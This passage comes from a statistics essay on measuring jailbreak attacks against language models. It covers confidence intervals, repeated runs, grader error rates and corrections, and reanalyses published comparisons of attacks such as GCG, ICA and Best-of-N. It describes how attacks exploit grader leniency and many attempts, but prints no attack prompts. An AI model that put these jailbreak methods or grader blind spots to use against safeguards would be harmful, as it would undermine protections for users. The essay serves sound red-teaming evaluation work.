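Indeed repeated the model's outputs rather than the grading, but the variance algebra is the same for any repeated measurement of an input. The advice to keep all of an input's repeats together therefore also applies to grading passes, as does the warning about majority votes. Suppose ten of attack A's 50 responses each have a 30% chance of being graded a success on any one pass. Averaging over many passes, these ten add 6 percentage points to A's success rate, but with a majority vote of five passes they add only about 3.

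The size of the coverage errors in Indeed's simulation does not carry over to the invented jailbreak study. In Indeed's simulation, differences between inputs made up only 2.5% of the variance of a single result, so coverage depended almost entirely on how the bootstrap treated the repeats. In the jailbreak study, behaviour effects make up 78% of the variance of a single graded difference. Resampling at both levels would give coverage of about 95.5%, and drawing one grade per behaviour would give about 97%. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* the two-level bootstrap did slightly better than the one that resampled only problems, because its extra noise roughly offset the ordinary bootstrap's tendency to produce slightly narrow intervals with 99 problems.

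#### More inputs or more repeats

The same share of variance determines whether repeats are worth paying for. If *ρ* is the share that lies between inputs, then with *N* inputs and *k* runs the width is proportional to

√[(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / (*kN*)].

Doubling the number of inputs always narrows the interval by 29%. Extra runs cannot narrow it below √*ρ* times its one-run width. This minimum is 16% of the one-run width in Indeed's simulation but 88% in the invented jailbreak study, where going from one grading pass to five narrows the interval no more than testing 61 behaviours instead of 50.

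Indeed recommends starting with three or five runs, or with a pilot if runs are expensive. A pilot is safer for grading because *ρ* varies so much. Indeed also compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Going from one run to five narrowed the interval for the difference by about 3% for Gemma 3 12B and by more than half for Qwen 3 8B.

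### Few behaviours and success rates near zero

The calculations for the invented study assume that the average is normally distributed and that the researcher knows its standard error. Both assumptions are weakest when test sets are small and successes are rare, as is common in jailbreak research.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how much this matters. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each at four sizes, ranging from three to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Both this interval and the bootstrap did worse on smaller datasets.

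The standard interval's coverage is worst when the true success rate is near 0 or 1. If an attack's true success rate is 2%, it has a 36% chance of failing on every behaviour in a study of 50. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has zero width. A bootstrap interval also has zero width, because resampling 50 zeros only gives more zeros. These cases alone reduce the standard interval's coverage to about 64%. In D'Oro and colleagues' data, most task configurations had either no successes or no failures in three attempts, and the standard interval's coverage fell to 25%.

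#### Intervals for a single success rate

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of from the observed rate. For an observed rate *r* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

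For 20 successes on 50 behaviours this gives 0.28 to 0.54, close to the standard 0.26 to 0.54. For no successes in 50 it gives 0 to 0.071. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and got no successes from single responses, so their result was compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar requests.

The Bayesian alternative first treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes on *n* behaviours, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), and the interval is its middle 95%. With no successes on 50 behaviours, the interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.070. The main simulation favours this method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally had coverage no worse than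 the standard intervals did.

#### Intervals for the difference between two attacks

A paired comparison needs its own method because it depends on the number of behaviours on which only one attack succeeds. If A alone succeeds on four of 50 behaviours and B alone succeeds on none, the standard interval for the difference is 0.005 to 0.155 and the bootstrap interval is 0.02 to 0.16, so both exclude zero. But if the attacks were equally effective, all four of these successes would belong to the same attack one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that A is better.

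In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation of paired results, the non-Bayesian methods all fell well short of the intended coverage on small datasets. They recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared this model with a wider range of methods and preferred a simpler one by Bonett and Price. The Bonett and Price method adds one imaginary behaviour on which only A succeeds and one on which only B succeeds, then applies the usual paired formula. In the example with four disagreements, its interval is −0.013 to 0.167, which includes zero. Its lowest coverage across Arawjo's artificial scenarios was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian model.

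Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. For paired pass-or-fail scores on 50 items, the ordinary bootstrap had coverage of only 83% in the artificial scenarios, but 93.5% when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results. Many of the artificial scenarios were deliberately lopsided, with nearly all the disagreements favouring one system, so the risk of low coverage depends on the pattern of results. A jailbreak comparison could well be lopsided if a strong attack succeeds on every behaviour where a weak one does, and on some others.

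For graded scores, an ordinary *t* interval on the paired differences is a reasonable choice. In Arawjo's simulations of continuous scores, it covered the true value about 95% of the time, even with 15 items.

Pass-or-fail scores averaged over several passes are a harder case because most differences are still exactly −1, 0 or 1 but some lie in between. Arawjo includes methods for repeated runs in the software but leaves their validation to later work. A researcher with few behaviours could calculate the Bonett–Price interval separately for each pass and check whether the conclusion changes.

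Small samples cause more trouble when the behaviours are related. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups of similar difficulty and found that, with little data, even the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage.

### Noise that the simulations leave out

A simulation tests a method only under the noise its programmer chose. For example, Indeed assumes that the inputs are a random sample and that runs on the same input are independent, and warns that the results will not apply everywhere. Real graders may violate the independence assumption. Ayyagari suspects that verdicts change at temperature zero partly because the computers process many requests together, so a result can depend on what else is running. If so, responses graded together could share errors, but the experiment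 did not test this explanation.

Errors shared across a grading pass can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose each pass shifts A's measured lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example. With five passes, the behaviour interval's coverage is 94% for 50 behaviours but 56% for 5,000. A simulation with independent grading errors would report 95% in both cases. A programmer can add shared shifts to the simulation, but their size can only be estimated from real grading data.

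Simulations also tend to assume that every response gets a grade. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, the software could not read a verdict in about 24% of Gemini's replies, and the main experiment required a stricter output format. If unreadable verdicts are more common for one attack's responses, dropping them biases the comparison, and resampling the remaining behaviours won't reveal the bias.

Simulations that sample from real results preserve realistic patterns of success and failure, but they can't reveal consistent scoring errors. Arawjo drew small samples from a large benchmark and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the truth, so any such error became part of the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead sets the correct verdicts and simulates a grader that makes systematic errors. For most true success rates in that simulation, the uncorrected interval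 almost never contains the true value. Finding such errors in a real grader requires trusted labels, usually from people.

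## Human-labelled validation: grader errors that neither interval contains

Neither regrading responses nor resampling behaviours reveals the mistakes that a grader makes consistently. Researchers find these mistakes by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses.

### How grader errors change a success rate

Two rates describe a pass-or-fail grader's errors. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity or recall, is the share of real successes that the grader passes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes. Specificity is 1 − FPR.

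Suppose an attack has a true success rate of *α*. The grader passes a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, which make up 1 − *α* of the responses. Therefore

expected measured ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a grader can create a difference between two target models. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's responses. Yet the expected success rates under the grader's labels are 0.60 for the first model and 0.46 for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first model, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. The grader is more lenient with the first model's responses, which cannot be seen from its overall accuracy.

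With 1,000 behaviours per model, the interval for the difference is about 0.14 ± 0.04, which excludes the true value of zero. A smaller study would have a wider interval, which would be more likely to include zero. Coverage would be about 71% with 50 behaviours per model, 19% with 200 and almost 0% with 1,000.

The same thing happens between two attacks on one model. If the grader has the same TPR and FPR for both attacks, subtracting one formula from the other gives

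measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

If the grader has the same error rates on both jailbreaks, it shrinks the gap between them but keeps its direction. With a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10, a true lead of 0.10 appears as 0.075. A shared bias therefore does not cancel completely under pass-or-fail scoring, whereas a constant offset on a graded score does.

If the grader's error rates differ between attacks, the attack with the lower true success rate can have the higher measured one. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 20% of behaviours and B on 30%, and the grader's TPR is 0.85 for both. If its FPR is 0.25 on A's responses and 0.05 on B's, the expected measured rates are 37% for A and 29% for B.

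Chouldechova and colleagues give reasons to expect such differences. Attacks that append odd character strings may confuse the target model into producing invented or garbled text, which common graders sometimes count as a successful jailbreak. The grader in the Generation Exploitation study made this error on some responses that contained only an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out. In another study, Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely often misled both a rule-based grader and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each target model and each jailbreak.

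### What human labels show

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four graders on 596 responses that Mazeika and colleagues had collected to validate the HarmBench classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. By that standard, 45% were harmful. The FPRs and measured rates below follow from Gao's published precision and recall.

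| Grader | TPR | FPR | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The success rate for the same 596 responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The classifier marks too many responses as successful, and the three general-purpose language models miss real successes. These three models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the results do not show how a large current model would perform. The classifier also had an advantage because the test set was built for it.

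#### Responses that a grader has already passed

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected a much larger set of 6,642 human labels to test whether graders stay accurate when the attack, the target model or the type of request changes. They chose 100 HarmBench behaviours at random and tried five attacks on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacks included direct requests, GCG and Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at each behaviour.

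Labellers scored the responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves. Paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the rest, and a review of 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful.

An automatic grader based on the work of Souly and colleagues first scored every response, and people labelled only those it scored as successes. They judged just 1,437 of these 6,642 responses (22%) to be harmful. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but its remark that labels become rarer from 1 to 5 fits 22%.) The labellers were also fairly generous to the attacker, since they counted a response as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

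Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and many graders did little better. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the score cut-off for harmful responses did not help much. JailJudge, another grader, ranked harmful responses from Llama above harmless ones only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

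Accuracy also varied by behaviour, averaging 70% on the 41 behaviours that were easiest to grade and less than 60% on all 100.

These errors changed the order of the attacks. On Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers removed the estimated share of false positives. Best-of-N has thousands of chances to produce a response that the grader wrongly passes, so this is a real-data example of the selection problem described earlier. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several apparent successes per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

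The title's "coin flip" refers to performance on a difficult subset of responses. One grader had already removed the plain refusals, so the other graders had few easy cases. This design also makes it impossible to tell how many real successes the first grader missed. The first grader's 22% precision applies to this pool of responses, many of which came from attacks with very many attempts, so its precision could be higher or lower in a study with one response per behaviour.

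The HarmBench classifier's accuracy depends heavily on which responses it grades. Gao found it 90% accurate on its own validation set. It agreed with the human labels on 78.3% of 200 examples in *JailbreakBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for comparing attacks. On the balanced set from Schwinn and colleagues, its accuracy was close to chance. A researcher therefore can't assume that the accuracy reported in a grader's original paper holds for a new attack.

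#### Better results, and differences between target models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more favourable validation result, with a combination of three graders agreeing with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses and producing few false positives. A third of the responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Attacks had rarely succeeded against these models in early runs, and clear refusals are easy to grade. The researchers also labelled every disagreement a second time without seeing the earlier verdicts. This catches human slips but tends to raise agreement, because nobody rechecks cases where the person and the grader made the same mistake.

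A grader that agrees well with human labels on average can still agree much less on some target models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, compared Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, with human labels. They agreed on 92.6% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 77.2% of those from DeepSeek 7B. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.12 for Qwen3 8B. Ranking these models by Llama Guard's labels would therefore mix differences in their safety with differences in how accurately Llama Guard grades them.

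Human labels also depend on a definition of success. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the grader labelled many refusals as compliance but made few errors in the other direction. The researchers report that, after the first round of labelling in that audit, they added a rule that a response counts as a refusal if it keeps the request's framing but leaves out the content. Such a rule can change the TPR and FPR even when the grader stays the same, so anyone using published error rates should check the labelling instructions first.

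### Comparing graders without many human labels

A cheaper check is to apply a second grader to the same responses. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie* for Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a language model and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 attack categories three times on three models at temperature zero, which gave about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. They then compared Garak's own graders, most of which look for particular words or patterns, with a language-model grader, Grok 4.1.

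The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. In the Misleading category, they disagreed on 97%. The gap between two graders' success rates can't exceed their rate of disagreement, but it can be much smaller if one grader's extra passes balance the other's. High disagreement is therefore a reason to check a result, but it doesn't show how far the success rate is off.

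To decide which grader was more reliable, Erez and colleagues used a third language model, GPT-5.2, with more detailed instructions. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's graders agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. But Garak's graders did better in four categories, so replacing them all with Grok would have made some results worse. A majority vote of three language models reached 88%, slightly below the best single model. Schwinn and colleagues found behaviours on which nearly all the graders agreed with each other but not with the human labels, so agreement among graders is weak evidence that they are right.

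Erez and colleagues put error bars of up to ±33 percentage points on Garak's success rates. Each bar extends on either side of Grok's success rate by the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it is not a confidence interval, and testing more behaviours would not shrink it. This method treats GPT-5.2's labels as correct. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with the model on 93% of them. Seven of GPT-5.2's ten false positives came from two categories, so even the reference grader is biased towards some attacks.

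### Correcting a success rate for known errors

Both Gao and Schwinn et al. suggest multiplying the measured success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of attempts it counts as successful that really are. This corrects for false positives but not for successes the grader missed. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's data, the corrected success rate is about 8%, while human labellers found 45%.

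Precision also depends on how often the attack succeeds. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835 in a set where 45% of responses were harmful. With the same TPR and FPR, an attack that truly succeeds 5% of the time would have a measured rate of 20%, and only a quarter of the passes would be real. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

Epidemiologists have a method that avoids both problems. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for the expected ASR to obtain the true rate:

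corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes real successes and failures equally often. For the attack with the 5% success rate, the correction gives (0.20 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or about 0.05, which matches the true rate.

The TPR and FPR have to come from a calibration set, a sample of responses with both human labels and the grader's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that allows for chance in this sample as well as in the test. Let *p* be the measured rate on *n* behaviours, and let the calibration set have *m*₁ real successes and *m*₀ real failures. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

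[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *α*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *α*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Suppose a grader passes 80 of 200 responses, for a measured rate of 0.40. In a calibration set with 100 real successes and 100 real failures, it had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, so its FPR is 0.10 and *J* is 0.75. The corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.40, which equals the measured rate. The two kinds of error cancel out because false positives (10% of the failures) and missed successes (15% of the successes) each make up 6% of all responses.

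The correction still widens the interval, from 0.40 ± 0.07 to 0.40 ± 0.11. The variance of the corrected rate is (0.0012 + 0.000324 + 0.000204) / 0.5625 = 0.0031. Dividing by *J* accounts for more than half of the extra width, since it would widen the interval to ± 0.09 even if the researcher knew the error rates exactly. The calibration sample adds the rest. With an unlimited number of behaviours, the interval would still be ± 0.06 because the calibration set would remain the same size.

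The paper also makes a small adjustment, in effect adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each sample. This has little effect here but helps when a rate is near 0 or 1. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels, the adjusted interval had close to 95% coverage at every true rate. For win rates between chatbots, with human votes treated as the truth, coverage was between 95% and 99%.

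#### Why these variances add

Earlier, adding a grader-only variance to the behaviour variance counted the same noise twice. The test and calibration variances can be added because they describe chance in two separate samples. For small errors,

error in corrected rate ≈ [error in *p* − (1 − *α*) × error in FPR − *α* × error in TPR] / *J*.

If the calibration responses are independent of the test responses, the error in *p* is unrelated to the other two errors, and the variances add up to the formula above. The first term, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, already includes re-run noise, so the formula needs no separate term for it.

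The variances no longer add if some responses belong to both samples. The calibration terms are too small when many of the labelled responses come from the same few requests. The calibration set of the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for example, has 859 responses but only 15 seed prompts. A bootstrap that draws whole behaviours from the calibration set, and separately from the test set, accounts for this clustering.

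#### Whether to use the human labels directly

A researcher with 200 human labels might do better without the automatic grader. If people labelled one response to each of the 200 behaviours in the example, the interval would be ± 0.07, compared with ± 0.11 for the corrected grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes the same comparison for seven language models that grade chatbot answers. None gave a more precise result than using the human labels directly, even with unlimited test items, although one grader did on an easier benchmark.

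The correction is more attractive when the test set is large or a suitable calibration set already exists. If the researcher has to collect new labels, the best split between failures and successes depends on which errors affect the result more. In the example, the best split of 200 labels is about 110 failures and 90 successes. When an attack rarely succeeds, it is best to label mostly failures, because the FPR then has much more influence on the result.

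### Correcting two attacks at once

Suppose the same grader passes 80 of attack A's 200 responses and 65 of B's. On 25 behaviours it passes only A's response, and on ten it passes only B's. The measured rates are 0.40 and 0.325, and the paired interval for the difference is 0.075 ± 0.057. If the error rates from the calibration set apply to both attacks, the corrected rates are 0.40 and 0.30.

The two corrected rates have dependent errors because they use the same estimates of TPR and FPR. If the calibration sample happens to underestimate the FPR, both corrected rates will be too high. Much of this error cancels in the difference, which simplifies to

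corrected difference = (A's measured rate − B's measured rate) / *J*.

Only the error in *J* remains. It adds little variance when the attacks have similar success rates, and the interval is 0.10 ± 0.077. Treating the two corrections as independent would give 0.10 ± 0.115, which includes zero. That width is approximately right if each attack has its own calibration set of 200 labels. A shared set therefore gives a narrower interval with half as many labels, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both attacks.

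Sharing a correction also has a serious weakness when the grader's bias has put the wrong attack ahead. Dividing by a positive *J* never changes the sign of the difference, so the correction only enlarges the false lead. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, *J* is 0.60 for both models, and a shared correction turns the false difference of 0.14 into 0.23. Correcting each model separately gives the right answer, 0.50 for each.

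#### A correction that made a comparison worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and the answer key determined which answers were correct. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both graders tested ranked it lower.

| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
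|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Corrected, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Corrected, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.066 |

The intervals for the shared correction ran from −0.493 to −0.194 and from −0.341 to −0.117, so both excluded the true difference. Separate calibration avoided this error, but its intervals were about 1 point wide, and the largest possible difference is 1. They were that wide because the correction divides by *J*, and the graders were poor at assessing Gemma 3's answers, with a *J* of only 0.09 and 0.18.

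Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system being compared, along with the difference between the two values and a confidence interval for that difference. A large difference suggests that the systems should not share a calibration set. For a jailbreak comparison, this means estimating *J* separately on each attack's responses.

A small difference in *J* does not prove that sharing a correction is safe. In the mathematics part of Fiedler's experiment, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 0.057 or 0.089, with intervals that excluded zero. This can happen because two models can have the same *J* but different TPRs and FPRs, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. Comparing the two error rates directly is therefore better than relying on *J* alone.

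#### Starting from the human labels

An alternative called PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result and uses the grader to make it more precise:

estimate = human rate on labelled responses + *λ* × (grader's rate on test responses − grader's rate on labelled responses).

PPI++ chooses the weight *λ* to minimise the variance. If the grader is uninformative, *λ* falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels, so the method avoids dividing by a small *J*. In Fiedler's mathematics data, PPI++ gave differences close to zero. In biology it put the right model ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at between 0.13 and 0.15, and most of its intervals excluded the true value.

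PPI++ needs a calibration set that is representative of the test set, including the share of real successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the original version of prediction-powered inference becomes biased when that share differs between the two sets, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased if the grader's error rates are the same in both. A researcher who labels a random sample of responses from each attack can use either method without relying on error rates measured on another attack.

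#### A regression with the grader as one of its terms

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, take a broader approach in *Skewed Score* (2025). They use Bayesian regression models in which a score can depend on whether a person or a language model gave it, as well as on features of the response such as its length or the model that wrote it. This allows a researcher to study the grader's biases and the main comparison in the same analysis. For two jailbreaks, a simple version would be

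log-odds of a pass = behaviour + attack + grader + attack × grader.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a pass to the chance of a fail. With human grading as the baseline, the attack term is the difference between the attacks when people grade them. The grader term is the language model's general leniency or strictness, and the last term is how much that leniency or strictness differs between the attacks.

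The example from Chouldechova and colleagues fits this form, with target models in place of attacks. If we ignore differences between behaviours, the human log-odds are zero for both models, since the true rate is 0.5, while the automatic grader's are 0.41 and −0.16. The final term therefore accounts for the whole gap of 0.57 between the grader's log-odds. To estimate that term for a jailbreak comparison, the researcher needs human labels for both attacks. With labels for only one, she can't tell whether the other attack works better or the grader's errors favour it.

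## Published jailbreak comparisons: what their intervals include

To check a published jailbreak comparison, readers need each attack's result on each behaviour, because they can't calculate the width of the paired interval from overall success rates alone.

The number of behaviours a study tests limits what it can show. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested defences on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), which studied how chance affects success rates, gives 1,000 prompts in its appendix but mentions a 10-prompt evaluation set in its main text. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses 264 "seed prompts" (behaviours before an attack alters them), with 24 in each of 11 hazard categories.

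The table shows how precise a paired comparison of two attacks could be at each size. It is based on one response and one grading pass per attacked behaviour, and on the invented study's variance of 0.205 for a single paired difference.

| Behaviours | Where the number comes from | Half-width of the 95% interval | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Monteuuis and colleagues, main text | 28 points | 40 points |
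| 24 | One MLCommons hazard category | 18 points | 26 points |
| 50 | Nguyen and colleagues | 13 points | 18 points |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | 9 points | 13 points |
| 264 | All MLCommons seeds | 5 points | 8 points |
| 510 | HarmBench | 4 points | 6 points |

The figures for 10 and 24 behaviours are rough, because the normal approximation is poor for such small samples. With 50 behaviours, a study would miss a true difference of 10 points about two times in three.

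### A ten-point lead with unknown overlap

Nguyen and colleagues report success rates against Vicuna of 44% for an attack called ICA and 34% for GCG. Qwen3-30B graded the responses using scoring instructions from Souly and colleagues. PAIR also scored 34%, but it could generate up to nine responses per request. ICA and GCG each supplied one response per request, so comparing those two is fairer.

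The rates correspond to 22 and 17 successes. Let *a* be the number of requests on which only ICA succeeded and *b* the number on which only GCG did. The variance of the difference is

[(*a* + *b*)/50 − ((*a* − *b*)/50)²] / 50.

The published totals give *a* − *b* = 5, but not *a* + *b*, which depends on how many requests both attacks succeeded on.

| Overlap | Both succeed | Only ICA | Only GCG | 95% interval for the difference |
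|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible | 17 | 5 | 0 | 10 ± 8 points |
| About what chance would give | 7 | 15 | 10 | 10 ± 19 points |
| None | 0 | 22 | 17 | 10 ± 24 points |

The interval could therefore run from 2 to 18 points or from −14 to 34. Even the first row is weak evidence for ICA. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, so the sign test gives p = 0.0625, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Any smaller overlap gives a weaker result.

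In this case the totals are enough to rule out significance by the sign test, but not to calculate an interval. With a larger gap, whether the difference is significant can also depend on how much the successes overlap. If ICA had succeeded 27 times and GCG 17 times, the sign test would give *p* = 0.002 with the greatest possible overlap and about 0.17 with none. Publishing the result for every behaviour would remove this uncertainty, as would publishing the number of behaviours on which both attacks succeed, only the first does, only the second does, and neither does.

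Eight attacks form 28 pairs for each target model and grader. If all eight were equally effective, we would expect one or two of those 28 intervals to exclude zero by chance. A reader who picks the most striking pair after seeing the results therefore needs stronger evidence than one who chose the pair in advance.

#### Clear leads in opposite directions

ICA leads GCG only under the Qwen3 grader. GCG leads by 90% to 40% under keyword matching and by 36% to 4% under the trained classifier. The half-widths for these two gaps are at most 19 and 15 points, however much the two attacks succeed on the same behaviours, so both intervals exclude zero in GCG's favour. An interval from resampling behaviours under one grader supports a claim about success as that grader scores it.

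The same is true of the attack's budget. In the main experiment, the rewriting attack led another attack, DeepInception, by 64% to 32% on Vicuna. Nguyen and colleagues then let each attack produce at most five candidate responses per request and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. With these limits, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The choice of 50 requests can't explain either lead, again whatever the overlap. The two experiments tested different procedures, so an interval for one doesn't indicate that the order would reverse in the other.

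The Qwen3 grader also marked Vicuna's responses to 24% of the same requests as successful when no jailbreak was used. Some of the attacks' successes, including part of ICA's 44%, may therefore have needed no attack. Per-request results for the unaltered prompts would show how many.

### Repeated runs counted as new behaviours

Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 prompts with five random seeds and put a 95% Wilson interval around each success rate, using *n* = 5,000. The formula treats all 5,000 results as independent, but the five runs on each prompt share that prompt's difficulty.

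The correction is called the design effect. Suppose each of *N* behaviours has *m* results, each with variance *σ*², and any two results on the same behaviour have a correlation of *ρ*. The sum of one behaviour's results has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, so its variance is

*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

Averaging over all *Nm* results gives

variance of the success rate = *σ*²/(*Nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

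The first factor is the variance for independent results, and the bracket is the design effect. With five runs and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The interval should therefore be √3.4 ≈ 1.8 times as wide, and the 5,000 results carry as much information as about 1,470 independent ones. For a success rate of 50%, the half-width grows from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

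Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this correlation by running the same attack on undefended Vicuna three times and comparing which of the 100 behaviours it succeeded on. The correlations between runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. The average was only about 0.30 on Llama 2 and for a second attack on Vicuna, which would make the factor for five runs about 1.5. The right correction depends on the attack and the target model, so researchers should estimate it from their own runs.

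A factor of 1.8 hardly matters when the interval is only ±1.4 points. The number of distinct behaviours matters much more, and Monteuuis and colleagues describe their data inconsistently. They say that all their experiments used a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, so it can't have supplied 1,000 different ones. In the main text they attribute some of the variation between runs to a 10-prompt set, on which one changed result shifts the success rate by 10 points. For ten prompts with five runs each, the corrected half-width at a 50% success rate would be about 26 points.

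Alotaibi and Ahmed also pool repeated runs. They give the attack's success rate on undefended Vicuna as 0.74, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.79 from 300 attempts on 100 behaviours. If the correlation between runs is 0.62, the design effect for three runs is 2.24, and the interval widens to about 0.67 to 0.81. Their significance tests pool the three runs in the same way. The weakest result they call significant has *p* = 0.0375, and a correlation of only about 0.06 between runs of the paired differences would raise it above 0.05.

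#### When ten verdicts must agree

Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful only if the grader labels it harmful in every one of *k* evaluations. Increasing *k* from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all their configurations. With the grader's temperature at zero, the rates for *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 were equal, so grader noise caused the drop.

They conclude that a single evaluation overstates success. But requiring ten unanimous verdicts changes the estimand, much as a majority vote does. If the grader passes a response 90% of the time, a single verdict counts it as a success with probability 0.9, while the unanimous rule does so with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The single verdict is an unbiased estimate of the average over endless regradings. The unanimous rule is useful for counting the successes that the grader passes consistently, but it penalises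 an attack with many borderline responses more heavily. In these experiments, the attacks ranked in the same order under both rules.

### Resampling behaviours within each run

Alotaibi and Ahmed also calculated behaviour intervals separately for each run. They tested seven safeguards, including filters and a guard model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. For each pair, they calculated the correlation across behaviours between the attack's success against one safeguard and its success against the other. For the intervals, they resampled the 100 behaviours with replacement 2,000 times in each of the three runs. The 63 intervals had a median width of 0.343.

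The three runs used the same behaviours, so only the attack's search, the responses and the grading could make their results differ. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the median gap between the highest and lowest correlations across the runs was 0.13. One pair had correlations of 0.55, 0.69 and 0.35, a gap of 0.34, which is about as wide as a typical interval.

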